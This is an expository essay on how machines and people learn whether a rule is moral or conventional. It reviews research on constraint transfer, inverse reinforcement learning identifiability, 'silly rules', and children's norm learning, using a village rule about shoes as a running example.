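Engineers have tested whether machines can learn a constraint in one setting and respect it in another. Anwar and colleagues began with Ant, a simulated walking robot that earns reward for moving away from its starting point. Walking backward is easier for it than walking forward, so they blocked the easy direction by forbidding every position more than 3 units behind the start. From demonstrations by an expert that respected this limit, their algorithm learned a constraint, which they then gave to two other robots:

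- **Point** earns reward for moving counterclockwise in a circle 10 units from the center, a path that runs into the forbidden region. It shares only its position with Ant, so for this test the researchers trained the constraint again on position alone.
- **Ant-Broken** is the original robot with two of its legs disabled.

Both robots performed as well as an expert. Anwar and colleagues also tried constraints from two simpler methods, a classifier that separates expert behavior from unconstrained behavior and a variant of a well-known imitation algorithm. Robots with these constraints never entered the forbidden region, so they would have scored perfectly on a count of violations alone. But they earned even less reward than robots that ignored the limit and had their runs cut short for it. The researchers concluded that the simpler methods had forbidden too much.

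The imitation variant had matched the main algorithm on the original robots, so success in training did not predict success after transfer. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, trace failures of this kind to constraints that have absorbed part of the task. Their method, transferable constraint learning, splits the reward that explains the demonstrations into two parts:

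overall reward = task reward + residual.

The designers specify what the task reward may depend on, such as the distance to a goal. Within that limit, the algorithm finds the task reward that explains as much of the behavior as possible and treats the rest as the constraint. For a new task, the designers write a new task reward and add the old constraint to it.

Jang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations for each.

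| Task | Constraint | What changed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tray-carrying | Don't let the object tilt more than 15° | The object, and in half the tests the range of starts and goals |
| Wiping | Press on the surface with a force of at least 0.8 | The curve of the surface |
| Wall-following | Stay between 0.1 and 0.15 units from the wall | The curve of the wall |

The tests used 6,000 environments for the tray and 100 random curves for each of the other tasks. The method had the lowest rate of violations in all the new environments. With the tray, it delivered the object upright in up to 89.1% of trials. Its largest lead over the next best method, Anwar and colleagues' algorithm, was 72%, on objects that were not in the training data for either method. That algorithm did about as well as two others when starts and goals resembled those in the demonstrations, but all three did much worse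 with new objects.

The researchers also tested their method on a real robot arm. After 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the arm carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. In another test, it used a constraint learned in simulation to move a ball along a curved wall it had not encountered before.

These experiments show that a machine can separate a prohibition from the task in which it learned the prohibition. But in every test the researchers changed the robot, the object, the surface or the goal and kept the constraint the same. Anwar and colleagues justify transfer by saying that constraints are often part of the environment and "are the same for different agents", and they give the example of a speed limit that applies to all vehicles. A legislature chose that limit, though, and the next country may have a different one, so the robot in the city needs to find out whether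 the constraint stays the same.

The assumption is reasonable for the tray, because an object that tilts too far will fall in any city, but it is less safe for some of the constraints that engineers hope to learn. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) taught a simulated robot a speed limit representing one user's preference. The robot could move at 0.58 meters per second in each direction, but this user wanted no more than 0.48 in one direction and 0.19 in another. After 30 demonstrations, the robot broke these limits 3.5% of the time, compared with 28.1% using Anwar and colleagues' algorithm.

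When Peng and Billard tested transfer, however, they used a different constraint, avoiding a set of cups on a table, and changed only the starting points and goals. They describe this as transfer to a related task "with the same constraint". The cups are in the way no matter who owns the robot, but a new owner might be happy with a speed of 0.58 meters per second.

To test for the problem in the village, experimenters would remove the constraint in some settings and score the robot on whether it stopped avoiding what it no longer needed to avoid.

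### Lifting the constraint

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran a small test of this kind in their 2023 study. An expert moved around a 36-cell grid with rewards in two cells and had to stay almost entirely out of two rectangular areas. Some learners were given these limits and inferred only the expert's reward. Others were not, and had to account for all the expert's behavior by reward alone. Every learner received the expert's exact pattern of behavior, so none lacked data.

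While the limits were in force, a learner that could assign a separate reward to each cell but did not account for the limits produced a plan only 0.01 short of the best possible score. When the researchers lifted the limits, its shortfall grew to 0.59. It had treated the expert's avoidance as part of what the expert wanted, so it kept following the prohibition after it no longer applied. A learner that could also assign a separate reward to each cell, but did account for the limits, fell only 0.0017 short after they were lifted.

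The better learner succeeded because it had information from outside the demonstrations. The researchers had told it what the limits were, and later that those limits no longer applied. The observer in the village would need someone to provide the same kind of information about shoes.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that, under certain conditions on the model of choice, a learned reward is sure to work in all slightly different environments and under all levels of the limits only if the data determine the reward up to a constant. A constant is harmless because it adds the same amount to every option. In the village, the costs under the moral and conventional hypotheses differ by λf(1 − g), which is not a constant because it is zero wherever the rule has backing.

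### What a guarantee of transfer requires

A learner can narrow down the reward by watching experts in more than one environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how different two environments have to be. Earlier results gave a yes-or-no condition on the pair, but they assumed that the learner knows the experts' behavior perfectly, and meeting the condition is not enough when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

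Their example has two states and two actions. The experts want to be in state 1, but the learner infers the opposite reward, for being in the other state. The expert's actions don't affect where it ends up in the first environment and affect it only slightly in the second, so both experts look almost optimal under the wrong reward. In a third environment, where actions matter more, a machine optimizing the wrong reward scores about 4.81 below the best possible score under the true reward.

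Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the difference between environments as an angle θ. Suppose each expert's behavior is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. A machine that pursues this reward in any new environment will then fall short, under the true reward, by at most

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)],

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Widening the angle from 10° to 60° makes this bound about 33 times smaller. In simulations, the two experts crossed a grid with the wind pushing one of them north and the other east, and the learned reward had to work in a south wind. Transfer improved as the wind grew stronger and the experts' environments became less alike. For a single expert, the researchers could guarantee approximate transfer only to environments close to the original.

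Their guarantees assume that all the experts pursue the same reward. People from two villages with different conventions can share a reward only if the description of a state includes backing, which lets the single formula λgf give different results in different places. But the guarantees also assume that the experts spend some time in every state. The record from the village contains no states without backing, so the guarantees do not cover it.

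### Separating a task from a partner

The constraint-transfer methods separate a goal from a prohibition. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separates what a task requires from what two partners have merely settled on, which is closer to the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Its idea of convention comes from Lewis.

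In the running example, two players each choose one of four levers and score a point only if both pull the same good one. In situation A only one lever is good, so any sensible partner will pull it. In situation B two levers are good, and each pair of players has to settle on one. A machine that plays with many partners will observe them all pulling the same lever in situation A but different levers in situation B.

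Shih and colleagues build this comparison into a neural network. One module, shared across partners, represents the task, and each partner also has a separate module. To choose an action, the machine multiplies the two modules' action probabilities and rescales the result. During training, a penalty pulls the shared module toward the machine's average response across partners. In situation A, that average puts all the probability on one lever. In situation B, if half the partners favor each good lever, it splits the probability equally between them. When a new partner arrives, the machine keeps the shared module and starts a new partner module, so it doesn't have to relearn the whole game. The researchers report that the method adapts quickly to new partners in a lever game, a block-placing task and the card game Hanabi.

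This is a good way to avoid carrying one partner's convention to another, but it depends on having partners who differ. If every partner in training had pulled the same lever in situation B, the average would look the same as in situation A, and the shared module would treat a convention as a requirement of the task. The same problem arises in a village where everyone takes off their shoes. The "rules" in this work are facts about which actions score points, so even perfectly separating conventions from task requirements would not show whether a prohibition is moral.

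Transfer is still difficult for systems that learn from people's feedback rather than their behavior. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) reviews such methods and lists among their challenges that developers cannot reproduce a trained agent's moral behavior in new environments. It adds that the agent can justify its decisions only by reporting that they maximized the reward. A fuller justification would help with transfer, because a robot that could say why hitting is wrong would have some basis for judging whether the reason still applies in the city.

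### Silly rules

So far the robot has had to judge each rule separately. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) treat a community's rules as a system and divide them by who gains from compliance. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people. Following what they call a silly rule, such as a dress code, gives other people no material benefit, though they may take offense at a violation and punish it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that such rules are not silly to the people who live by them.

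This division differs from the one between moral rules and conventions. Driving on the left is a convention, but it is an important rule in this sense because each driver who complies protects the others. A believer may hold that a rule about head coverings applies everywhere, which would make it a moral rule in the psychological sense, even though breaking it causes no material loss.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take their main example from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The arrows are 1.4 to 1.7 meters long, to suit the owner's height, and have only dark feathers. The men smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, and keep the finished arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows, used 9, and shot most of their game with a shotgun.

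A machine that learned arrow-making from the Awá through inverse reinforcement learning might work out which steps make an arrow fly well and leave out the rest. Smoking the shaft may harden and straighten it, but smoking the feathers seems to do nothing. The Awá treat these practices as rules, so the machine's arrows would work but would offend the people it was supposed to learn from. One Awá man makes arrows 2.3 meters long with brightly colored feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialize with the rest of the village. Bright feathers belong on the headbands and bracelets that men wear in religious rituals, and the Awá associate them with spirits and ancestors.

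### Why a group might benefit from silly rules

To explain why a community would spend effort on such rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled encounters in a group that relies on its members to punish violations.

1. Two members meet, and chance makes one of them the potential victim and the other a bystander.
2. Some members are punishers, who always act against violations. They pay a small cost in every encounter to signal this.
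3. An outsider decides whether to break a rule, and complies only if the bystander is a punisher.
4. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 from compliance and loses 1 from a violation. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

Ignoring the payoff lost to signaling, belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so members estimate it from the people they meet. They can leave at any time for a payoff of zero. Those who leave never return, because they stop receiving information that could change their minds.

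Silly rules make it less risky to find out whether bystanders punish violations. A member may lose 1 when she discovers a non-punisher under an important rule, but she loses nothing when she discovers one under a silly rule. In the model, silly encounters are added to the important ones, so if 90% of encounters involve silly rules, a member has ten chances to observe a bystander for every important encounter. If signaling is free, the benefit of knowing the exact share of punishers provably falls to zero as silly encounters come to dominate, because members already know nearly all they need.

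They then simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each combination of settings.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' initial belief | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, held with confidence | Groups shrink and collapse more often as signaling costs rise |
| Unfounded doubt | 60% | 60%, held weakly | If signaling is cheap, more groups survive and keep more members |
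| Real decline | 40% | 60%, held weakly | If signaling is cheap, groups collapse sooner, to their members' benefit |

The simulation represents confidence by imaginary past observations. A confident member starts as if she had met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so meeting one more non-punisher lowers her estimate of the share of punishers from 60% to 59%. A doubtful member starts with 1.2 and 0.8, so a single non-punisher lowers her estimate from 60% to 40%, below the level at which staying is worthwhile. Doubtful members may therefore leave a good group after a little bad luck, unless they can collect more evidence without losing much. When 90% of encounters involved silly rules, about 75% of the doubtful groups still existed after 250 rounds, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members before they stabilized.

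These results depend on the assumption that a punisher enforces every rule. If people in a community scold visitors about their clothes but ignore theft, someone who judged the community's safety by how its dress code is enforced would overestimate how safe it is to live there.

### Two mistakes about rules in general

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that a machine that fails to distinguish the two kinds of rule will make two mistakes. One is expecting all rules to vary equally from place to place. Important rules help people live together and tend to change only for a reason, whereas silly rules can vary for any reason or none. Suppose 90% of communities restrict dangerous driving and 20% share a particular dress code. A machine that averaged the two figures would expect to find each rule in 55% of communities. It would then enforce the dress code in places that don't have one and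 expect other people to drive less safely than they do.

The other mistake is to treat every enforced rule as equally important. This does no harm while a machine can comply with all of them. When compliance becomes difficult, the machine would cut back on all the rules equally, although it should protect the important ones and compromise on the rest. Equal treatment distorts H in the threshold, whereas the pooled figures distort p.

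Both corrections require the machine to know which rules are important, and a record of people complying does not show who benefits.

### Whether a machine may discard silly rules

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that a robot should not ignore a rule just because it confidently judges the rule to be silly. The robot could ignore such rules if breaking them harmed nobody, because H would then be close to zero and the threshold close to 1.

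Köster and colleagues simulated agents that forage for berries, one kind of which is poisonous. The poison takes effect only after a delay, so agents struggle to connect it with the berry. They learn to avoid the berry better if eating it is taboo, meaning that other agents punish those who eat it. The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. This improved the group's overall returns, even though the rule wasted food and effort and protected nobody. They argue that pointless rules can help agents learn how to enforce and comply with norms in general, which makes the group better at enforcing the norms that matter. An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), found the improvement in outcomes in the middle stages of learning.

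So a silly rule can have an indirect value that does not show up in any single act of compliance. The evidence comes from simulated groups of agents that are still learning to enforce their rules. It does not show that a human community would suffer if one visiting robot ignored its dress code, though large numbers of machines could have a different effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether filling a highway with self-driving cars that ignore silly rules would deprive human drivers of information, much as having fewer such rules would. They also leave open whether robots that do enforce silly rules would make those rules more fixed and therefore less useful as signals.

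The indirect value also exists only within the group that enforces the rule. The second taboo could have been on any harmless berry, as long as the agents punished those who ate it. A robot among the Awá therefore has a reason beyond politeness to use dark feathers, but it has no such reason to insist on them among people who have never had the rule.

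## Variation across contexts as a cue

Suppose the village council suspends the rule about shoes for a month, and the householders go along with it. The observer can now see how residents behave when the rule has no backing, which a year of ordinary visits could not show. In the earlier notation, g = 0, so a resident whose hands are full wears her shoes inside 4.7% of the time if the rule is moral and 73.1% of the time if it is a convention.

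### How quickly the tie breaks

After each entrance, the observer multiplies the odds by the ratio of the observed behavior's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Compliance has a probability of 0.953 under the moral hypothesis and 0.269 under the conventional one, so it favors the moral hypothesis by about 3.5 to 1. A violation favors the conventional hypothesis by 0.731 to 0.0474, or about 15 to 1.

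| What the observer sees while the rule is suspended | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|
| One resident complies | 3.5 to 1 for moral |
| Three comply | 44 to 1 for moral |
| One violates | 15 to 1 for conventional |
| Three comply and one violates | 2.9 to 1 for moral |

In this model, one violation outweighs two acts of compliance as evidence of whether someone holds a moral rule, because people who hold such a rule seldom break it. Compliance is weaker evidence because more than a quarter of residents would take off their shoes even if they felt no obligation to.

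Data from the same month also let us estimate α and β separately in the mixed case, where a violation lowers utility by α + βg. Entrances with the rule in force showed only that α + β = 4. With the rule suspended, behavior depends on α alone. If residents keep their shoes on in 27 of 100 entrances, the log odds of a violation are ln(27/73) = −0.99. The model sets these log odds equal to 1 − α, so α is about 2, with a standard error of about 0.23, and β is also about 2.

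Compliance is informative only if people would like to break the rule. Suppose residents prefer bare feet anyway, so that wearing shoes indoors is worth −3 to them instead of 1. They would comply 99.9% of the time under the moral hypothesis and 95.3% under the conventional one, so each act of compliance would favor the moral hypothesis by only 1.05 to 1. Similarly, if villagers travel abroad and hit nobody, that is little evidence that their rule against hitting is moral unless they had something to gain from hitting.

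### Sweden's change of sides

On September 3, 1967, Swedish drivers switched from driving on the left to driving on the right because their government had decided that they should. The same people were driving on the same roads as the day before. Until then, an observer could not have told whether they were following the rule "keep left" or the rule "keep to the side the law prescribes". The switch showed that they had not been committed to keeping left whatever the law said.

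The switch was not as clean a test as the council's suspension, which left residents free to do as they liked. Sweden's government backed the opposite rule, and once other drivers had moved, anyone who stayed on the left risked a head-on collision. Even a driver who considered keeping left a sacred duty had a strong reason to change sides. The switch also cannot show whether drivers were following the law or one another, since the law and other drivers' behavior changed at once.

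The law banned running people down both before and after the switch. With g = 1 on both days, the two hypotheses predict the same careful driving, and the likelihood ratio is still 1. The ban's survival doesn't show that the rule is moral either, because Sweden's legislators may have left it alone because they thought no legislature could make running people down acceptable, or merely because nobody would gain from repealing it.

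To tell in the same way whether the ban on running people down is moral or conventional, an observer would need to watch how people behave while a government permits it. Governments change rules about driving sides and dress far more readily than rules against injuring people. Cases where a rule has lost its legal backing are therefore easiest to find for the rules where a robot's mistakes would do the least harm.

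### Learning which groups a rule covers

Few learners see an authority suspend a rule. Learners more often find out whom a rule covers, because they hear adults correct some people and not others. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested how people use such evidence. They call a rule parochial if it covers only certain groups, and inclusive if it covers everyone.

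Participants learned about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks.

1. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. On an island with 20 Glerks and 80 Hibbles, this meant 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles.
2. A video picked out four ribbon wearers from one group, the target group, and labeled each one with the words "This is against the rule."
3. Participants judged whether other individuals were breaking the rule. These included another ribbon wearer from the target group, one from the other group, and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg, also in a ribbon.
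4. They stated the rule in their own words and rated their confidence, then did the whole task again with hats.

The researchers randomly assigned 480 adults to islands where the target group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the population.

These percentages matter because of the size principle, which favors the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples. May (2023) explains it with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks a die with 6 to 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, never getting more than 5. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided one is about 460 times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided one.

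The ribbons work the same way. Suppose the video draws its examples at random from all the violations on the island with 20 Glerks. If the rule covers only Glerks, there are 7 violations, and the chance of drawing any one of them is 1/7. If the rule covers everyone, there are 35, and the chance is 1/35. Each example that turns out to be a Glerk therefore favors the parochial rule by 5 to 1, and four examples favor it by 5⁴ = 625 to 1. In general, if the target group is a share s of the population, n examples favor the parochial rule by

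(1/s)ⁿ to 1.

With four examples, this gives a ratio of 16 to 1 when s is 50% and 2.4 to 1 when it is 80%, and no preference when it is 100%. A learner can therefore narrow down a rule without being told whom it does not cover.

| Target group's share of the island | Adults confined the rule to the target group | Adults applied it to everyone | Adults applied it to the other group's ribbon wearer | Ideal learner's probability of an inclusive rule |
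|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 54% | 24% | 28% | 0.2% |
| **50%** | 45% | 37% | 39% | 6% |
| **80%** | 43% | 44% | 48% | 29% |
| **100%** | 19% | 71% | 71% | 50% |

The first two columns of results omit the 12% of trials that fit no clear pattern. In most of these, the adult did not apply the rule even to the target group. In the rest, the adult applied it to the target group and one of the two outsiders. The last column is for a learner who starts with even odds and follows the formula. Adults shifted in the direction the formula predicts, as did their own statements of the rule. The share of inclusive statements rose from 30% on the 20% island to 78% on the 100% island.

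The 120 children, aged five to eight, saw only the 20% and 80% islands. Seven- and eight-year-olds responded to the proportions much as adults did. They confined the rule to the target group in 33% of trials on the 20% island and 18% on the 80% island, and applied it to everyone in 24% and just over half of trials, respectively. Five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone in about 60% of trials on both islands and seldom confined it to the target group. Children's statements of the rule were more sensitive to the evidence than these judgments. Across all ages, 45% of the statements were parochial on the 20% island and 31% on the 80% island.

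Adults and children both extended the rule to the other group more often than the ideal learner would. On the 20% island, 28% of adults' judgments and 52% of children's did so, compared with a predicted 0.2%. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may start by assuming that rules apply broadly. Many psychologists have proposed the opposite bias, in which children automatically treat a group's habits as rules for that group alone. An earlier meta-analysis of 40 results from 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, *Is children's norm learning rational?* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2021), found no bias toward narrow rules and possibly one toward inclusive rules.

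However, a prior in favor of inclusive rules can't fully explain the adults' answers. If the share of adults who extend the rule equals the probability they assign to an inclusive rule, they must have started with odds of about 240 to 1 in its favor on the 20% island, 10 to 1 on the 50% island and 2 to 1 on the 80% island, so no single prior fits all three. The answers fit better if adults start with even odds and heavily discount the evidence. If the four examples together count as only about 0.6 of an example, the formula gives 28%, 40% and 47%, close to the observed 28%, 39% and 48%.

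Such a discount may have been sensible for participants who suspected that the examples were chosen deliberately, because the size principle assumes that examples are drawn at random from all the violations. If the makers of the video had decided beforehand to look only at Glerks, all four examples would have been Glerks whichever rule was in force, so they would favor neither hypothesis.

The study also gave its participants labels, which a demonstration does not contain. Ribbons were equally common in both groups, so participants could learn about the rule only from the labels, not from the behavior. The study tested which groups a rule covers but not whether the rule depends on authority, since nobody asked whether ribbons would be acceptable if the islanders dropped the rule. An inclusive rule can still be a convention, like a speed limit that applies to both residents and tourists.

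### Agreement as a sign of universality

Another cue is how widely people agree. May recounts the philosopher Shaun Nichols's example of a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month. She may think this is true everywhere until she hears people in films call July a summer month. She can explain the disagreement by supposing that each answer is right in its own hemisphere.

In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols (2020) argue that consensus can be evidence about whether a moral claim is universally true, and they report several experiments in which people used it that way. Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols summarize the pattern in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, writing that people are more likely to treat a moral claim as universal when told that the vast majority agree with it than when told that a bare majority do.

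A small calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly when it has one answer everywhere, and opinions divide evenly when the answer depends on a person's background. If a learner who doesn't know the answer asks ten people, a nine-to-one split favors a universal answer by about 20 to 1, while a five-to-five split favors a relative answer by about 165 to 1.

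How we interpret a split in opinion also depends on the subject. Sytsma and colleagues note that if 75% of people accept a scientific claim, we tend to think the others are mistaken, but if 75% find a piece of music beautiful, we tend to think the others have different taste. Even when the answer is relative, some opinions can be wrong. July is a winter month in Sydney and a summer month in Stockholm, so a person who calls it a spring month is wrong in both cities. In their final study, Ayars and Nichols found that people who rejected universalism still tended to regard highly unusual positions as mistaken.

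The calculation assumes that the ten people formed their opinions independently. If they all learned their answer from one teacher, their answers count as one opinion, and a single opinion fits both hypotheses equally well. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, argue that relying on consensus may itself destroy this independence. Someone who concludes from wide agreement that a question has one right answer has a reason to join the majority, which makes the agreement look even wider to the next person.

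Sytsma and colleagues simulated this process in populations of 1,000 agents who regularly sampled one another's opinions. In some runs, opinion began evenly divided and every agent believed there was one right answer. When agents were only slightly more attached to that belief than in the initial settings, the whole population came to agree. The simulation contained no right answer, but an observer who arrived at the end would see a perfect consensus.

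Moss, Montealegre and colleagues offer a rival explanation of what people mean by calling a moral claim universal. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, they propose that such judgments act as social signals. If so, whether a person calls a claim universal may depend partly on how tolerant she wants to appear, as well as on how many people agree with her.

### Theorems about several environments

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked out how much the environment must vary for a learner to recover a reward that stays the same.

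In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability is mostly a difference in units, since doubling every reward or adding 5 to each one leaves behavior unchanged in every environment. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behavior in some environment, but not in the one the learner has observed. The ambiguity between moral rules and conventions is of this second kind, so observing behavior in the right environment can resolve it.

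In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to location x. It may also value location y, though less than x, and pass through y when this doesn't lengthen the route. The learner can test this by rearranging the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent then goes to y, the learner knows that it values y, and something about how much.

Amin and Singh then imagine a learner who can attach any result to any action.

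1. The learner offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until it finds the best state. It finds the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, it offers a choice between staying put and taking a gamble between the best and worst states.
3. It adjusts the odds of each gamble until the agent is nearly indifferent. Those odds show where the state falls on a scale from worst to best.

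The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the learner tolerates. For 1,024 states, the learner needs 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 more to find the worst, and about 7 to place the rest to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, in simulated mazes where the most valuable of 100 cells was worth 10, the researchers' best result from a single maze had an error of more than 5.

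No observer has this much control over a village. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that two suitably different environments can be enough. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. A learner who watches one expert forever can determine only n(k − 1) of them, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, leaving n free. A second expert with the same reward, acting in an environment where actions have different effects, gives the learner nk equations in 2n unknowns. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. Two experts in the same environment can also suffice if one gives more weight to future rewards than the other.

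*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether two environments "differ enough". The learner builds a matrix from the effects of each action in both environments and calculates its rank, the number of independent columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 trials with randomly generated 18-state environments, the rank was always 35, the required value.

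They also proved a negative result, though it doesn't rule out this approach. If the state includes a variable that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather, then no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward. Backing is such a variable for a resident who has no influence over the council. She may be happier in years when the rule is in force, but she can't affect whether it is, so her choices never reveal this preference. Her choices about shoes can still reveal how much a violation lowers her reward with backing and without it, which is all the observer needs.

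Rolland and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid where wind pushes the agent around. Watching four experts, each under a different wind pattern, was not enough to identify the full reward, but an agent trained on the inferred reward behaved optimally under a new pattern. They proved that rewards learned from two environments are guaranteed to work in a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would not narrow them down further. Two villages with the same rule about shoes do not meet this condition for the city, because watching a villager there would narrow down the possible rewards considerably.

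Villin and colleagues express a similar limit as a bound on how badly a learned reward can perform in a new environment. One part of the bound shrinks with more demonstrations. The other part depends on aspects of the reward that none of the observed environments reveals, so more demonstrations from those environments cannot reduce it. For example, this part is as large after visiting a hundred villages that all enforce the rule as after visiting one.

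Their method also lets a learner choose where to watch the expert next. In random mazes, a learner that always chose the most informative maze did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The first learner often chose mazes with every goal walled off, because the expert's aimless wandering there showed that the ordinary cells were all worth the same. By similar reasoning, the best place to watch a villager is where the rule has lapsed and she would gain by breaking it.

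### Whether people in different places share a reward

These theorems assume that every expert pursues the same reward, which is reasonable for one robot in several mazes. Conventions seem to violate this assumption, because wearing shoes indoors lowers a villager's reward by 4 but doesn't affect a city-dweller's. A learner that pooled equal numbers of entrances from both places would see shoes worn indoors 39% of the time. It would infer that wearing them lowers everyone's reward by about 1.45, and would predict behavior badly in both places.

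Cao and colleagues proved that when two environments differ enough, the experts' behavior either determines a shared reward up to a constant or shows that no shared reward exists. But the theorem applies only if we know exactly how the experts behave, and it does not explain why their rewards differ.

Including backing in the state description restores a shared reward, but it can conceal a real difference between the two communities. Suppose villagers regard the rule as moral, with α = 4 and β = 0, while city-dwellers don't care about shoes, so both numbers are 0 for them. Villagers will break the rule 4.7% of the time and city-dwellers 73.1% of the time. A convention that everyone shares, with α = 0 and β = 4, produces the same two rates.

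Comparing any number of communities at home therefore cannot show which kind of rule the villagers have. The observer has to see the same people with and without backing, for instance by following villagers on a trip to the city. Sweden's switch was useful because the drivers were the same before and after.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of a single reward. They pool data from many agents in the same environment and assume that each agent's reward is a mixture of a few common components. An agent need not visit every state, as long as others do. A learner could use this method to estimate what villagers would do without backing, based on data from other people who have been in that position. But the estimate is reliable only if the same few components describe everyone, and the learner cannot confirm this from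 a record of villagers at home.

### When variation misleads

Some conventions are so widespread that an observer will struggle to find a place without them. Chess players everywhere forbid moving a pawn backward, although they could agree to allow it. A survey of a hundred countries would find the rule in force in each, so g = 1 throughout, and would provide no evidence about authority-dependence. A learner that took agreement as a sign of universality would put the rule about pawns in the same class as the rule against hitting.

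Observers can also make the opposite mistake and take a moral rule for a convention because people often break it. Many people think lying for personal gain is wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say, yet lie when the gain is large. In the model, a moral rule with λ = 4 has a violation rate of 4.7% if breaking it is worth 1, but 73.1% if breaking it is worth 5. An observer who underestimated the temptation would count each lie as 15 to 1 evidence for a convention. Widespread violation shows that a rule is weak relative to the temptation, which can be true of both moral and conventional rules.

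Communities with a common history also provide less evidence than the same number of independent communities. Many of the countries that drive on the left were once under British rule, so their agreement does not show that each one separately discovered that left is better. If ten villages all took their rules from the same founding settlement, finding a rule in all ten is closer to one observation than to ten. Counting the villages separately would make an inherited convention look universal.

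The last difficulty is that people can travel and still be under the same authority. Pupils who wear their uniform on a school trip abroad are still under their teacher's charge. A believer who keeps a dietary rule while traveling may think that the religious authority behind it covers the whole world. Suppose an observer watches villagers in the city and assumes that g = 0, when there is an even chance that they still feel bound by the council. One act of compliance then favors the moral hypothesis by only 1.6 to 1, and three favor it by just under 2 to 1 instead of 44 to 1. Further compliance can never push the ratio above 2 to 1, because if the rule is conventional, there is an even chance that it still binds all the villagers. If they certainly still feel bound by the council, their compliance is not evidence for either hypothesis.

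Changes of place and changes in what an authority permits test different properties of a rule. Villagers who follow a rule in a city where their council still has authority over them may show that the rule applies in other places, but not that it would still hold if the council allowed people to break it. To test for authority-dependence, the observer needs people to stay in the same place while the authority changes what it permits, as in the month when the council suspended the rule about shoes.

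## Harm to others as a cue

An observer who never sees the council suspend a rule can still predict much of what would happen if it did. Hitting would still hurt if the council permitted it, whereas shoes in the living room would probably stop bothering people once everyone wore them there. These predictions come from what the observer knows about bodies and expectations, and the record of who complied adds nothing to them. Because the predictions differ between the two rules, they can give the observer different starting odds that each rule is moral, which a preference for short formulas cannot do.

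### How a child might see that hitting is wrong

Turiel argued that a child who sees one person harm another can work out for herself that the act is wrong, even if no adult has told her so. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a nursery school child wants a swing that another child is using, so he pushes the other child off and hits him. Turiel believed that a child watching this would reason in roughly these steps. She connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt and considers the attacker's reason. She then imagines the same scene without the attack, judges that the victim would have been better off, and infers that people should not hit each other. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011), in *When sentimental rules collide*, describe the central step as mentally undoing the act.

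Some experiments suggest that young children judge acts by their effects. In *Intention, Act, and Outcome in Behavioral Prediction and Moral Judgment*, 72 children aged three to five and 24 undergraduates considered acts in either the ordinary world or one with strange causes and effects, where hitting might give pleasure. Most participants at every age judged whether an act was acceptable by its outcome alone, although three-year-olds struggled to predict what people in the strange world would do. In *Children's judgments of psychological harm in normal and noncanonical situations*, participants from age three to adulthood thought it wrong to frighten or embarrass an unwilling person, even if the victim's reaction was unusual. Someone who had only memorized a list of forbidden acts would not answer this way. But visible suffering cannot be the only cue, because children sometimes show moral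 concern when nobody is in distress (Rottman et al., 2017).

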